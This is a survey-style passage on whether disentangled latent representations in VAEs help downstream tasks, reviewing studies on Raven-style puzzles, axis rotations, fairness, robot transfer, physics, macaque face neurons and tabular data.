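In 2019, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and colleagues made abstract visual puzzles from dSprites and Shapes3D in the style of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a grid of pictures by working out its rules. They trained 3,600 networks to solve the puzzles from the codes of 360 trained VAEs. Networks with more disentangled codes generally did better, and in particular learned from fewer examples. But in 2024, Ruiqian Nai and colleagues found that the amount of information in a code predicted success on such puzzles better than its disentanglement did. They explained the earlier result by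 noting that more disentangled codes also tend to be more informative. Locatello and colleagues had already found no reliable gain in sample efficiency from disentanglement when they predicted the factors themselves.

A cleaner test is to rotate the axes of one code and train the same classifier on both versions. The rotation keeps all the information, so any difference in performance must come from the axes. The result depends on the classifier. A linear classifier without a penalty on its weights can undo the rotation exactly. A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so it needs many comparisons to follow a diagonal boundary.

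Nelson and colleagues included this control in the microscope experiment described earlier, which used a classifier made of decision trees. For the gene MTOR, the average score over six experiments was 0.705 with ICA's axes and 0.679 after a random rotation. ICA scored between 0.023 and 0.043 higher for each of the six genes tested. It also concentrated the useful information in fewer coordinates. With ICA, a classifier that used only the most important quarter of the coordinates scored 39% higher than one that used the rest, compared with 29% after a random rotation. This is good evidence that the choice of axes can matter on real data, although the gains are modest and the network was a pretrained masked autoencoder, not a VAE or GAN.

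Roth and colleagues also used decision trees to predict the factors from their codes. Without correlations in the training data, the relative benefit of the support penalty grew from 4% to 45% as they reduced the number of labelled images. That fits the idea that separate axes help most when labels are scarce. But the encoders they compared may also have differed in how much information they kept.

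### Fairness

Suppose a bank wants to predict a person's income from a representation without using their sex. The bank could delete the latent for sex if there is only one and it encodes nothing else, but if several latents mix sex with other properties, deleting them all would also remove useful information.

Träuble and colleagues measured unfairness through the mutual information between latents and factors, treating one of the correlated factors as sensitive and the other as the target. Unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation. Training on pairs reduced it substantially, sometimes to zero. Locatello and colleagues had earlier studied independent factors and found that more disentangled representations tended to be fairer, though unsupervised ones could still be unfair.

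Even perfect disentanglement does not guarantee equal outcomes. If men in the data have higher incomes on average, accurate income predictions will also be higher for men on average, whether or not the representation has a separate latent for sex. The bank also needs some labels to find out which latent to delete. The standard unsupervised methods are weakest when factors are correlated, as sensitive attributes and targets often are in real data where fairness is a concern.

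### From simulated to real robots

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) brings together two large robot-arm studies of how representations transfer to new conditions. The first, published in 2021, used a million simulated images and more than 1,800 labelled photographs of the real robot. In that study, disentanglement was a good predictor of how well a network could estimate the factors under new conditions.

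The second study, from 2022, used 240 representations to train more than 10,000 control policies in simulation. Many of the policies coped well with changed conditions, including the move to the real robot. The best guide to how well a policy would cope was a simple test of whether a small network could still predict the factors from the representation when conditions changed. Anyone choosing a representation for a robot can run this test with a modest set of labelled images. It measures whether the information remains usable more directly than a disentanglement score from the training environment does.

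### Physical systems and single neurons

In physics, Muñoz-Gil and colleagues developed VAIR, a network that learns from the outcomes of known experiments. They tested it on an artificial problem with four factors, the paths of a classical particle and measurements of small quantum systems, and report that it separated the factors where standard VAEs failed. The trained network's noise levels also show which properties each experiment depends on. VAIR needs to know which experiment produced each result, so its success isn't evidence that a β-VAE could find physical properties from unlabelled measurements.

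In 2021, Irina Higgins and colleagues compared the latents of β-VAEs trained on faces with the responses of single neurons in a face-selective area of the macaque brain. Individual latents matched individual neurons more closely than the units of several other models did, including networks trained to classify faces and a hand-designed model of face appearance. The researchers also reconstructed new faces by converting the activity of a handful of neurons into latents and decoding them.

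The one-to-one match between latents and neurons matters because it depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the latents would make no difference to how well a regression on all of them predicts the neurons, but it would change which single latents match single neurons. The result therefore suggests that the β-VAE and this brain area divide up faces in similar ways. It does not show that the brain learns by minimising a similar loss, because both might pick out the same axes simply because some changes, such as turning the head, alter the image much more than others. It also does not show that these axes are the true factors behind a face, since nobody has recorded those factors.

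### Image results and tables of data

VAEs are also used on tabular data, such as to fill in missing values or generate artificial records. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, tested whether findings from images hold for tabular data. They trained five kinds of VAE on dSprites and four tables, using three seeds for each combination, which gave 75 models. To measure how strongly a latent affects the output, they moved it from three standard deviations below its mean to three above and averaged the absolute change in the output values.

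The table compares an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE at $\beta=4$. The last column gives β normalised for ten latents, using the method from the original β-VAE experiments.

| Data | Input values | Effect of a latent, VAE | β-VAE | Reconstruction error, VAE | β-VAE | Normalised β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | about 100 | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Bank Marketing | about 50 | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
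| Credit Default | 23 | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Wine Quality | 11 | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 3.6 |
| dSprites | 4,096 | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

On Adult Income, the β-VAE's latents had almost no effect on the output, while on dSprites they kept most of their effect. Roy and colleagues, like Lang and colleagues, explain the difference by saying that table columns are less redundant than neighbouring pixels.

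A simpler part of the problem may be that $\beta=4$, once normalised, is a much stronger setting for a table with 11 columns than for an image with 4,096 pixels. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Adult Income has the lowest normalised β of the four tables and the worst collapse. The paper tests only one value of β, so a smaller one might have worked on all four tables. The image results also need checking, because if the pixels were 0 or 1, as the paper describes, a completely black image would have an error well below 0.25. The shapes in dSprites cover far less than a quarter of the frame.

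Modularity was also about a quarter lower on the tables, averaging 0.092 compared with 0.125 on dSprites, although the paper's abstract reports a difference of roughly half. The data may explain part of the difference, since the factors in dSprites are independent while columns such as age, education and occupation are correlated. The β-VAE, however, was more modular on the tables, where few of its latents remained active.

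Roy and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the latents and compared their performance with the properties of each model. Neither MIG nor modularity correlated significantly with classification performance. The strongest predictor was how selectively each latent affected the output, with a correlation of 0.46. Someone using a VAE on a tabular dataset is therefore better off tuning β on that dataset and testing the classifier or imputation task directly, because a model's ranking on dSprites gives little information about how it will perform there.
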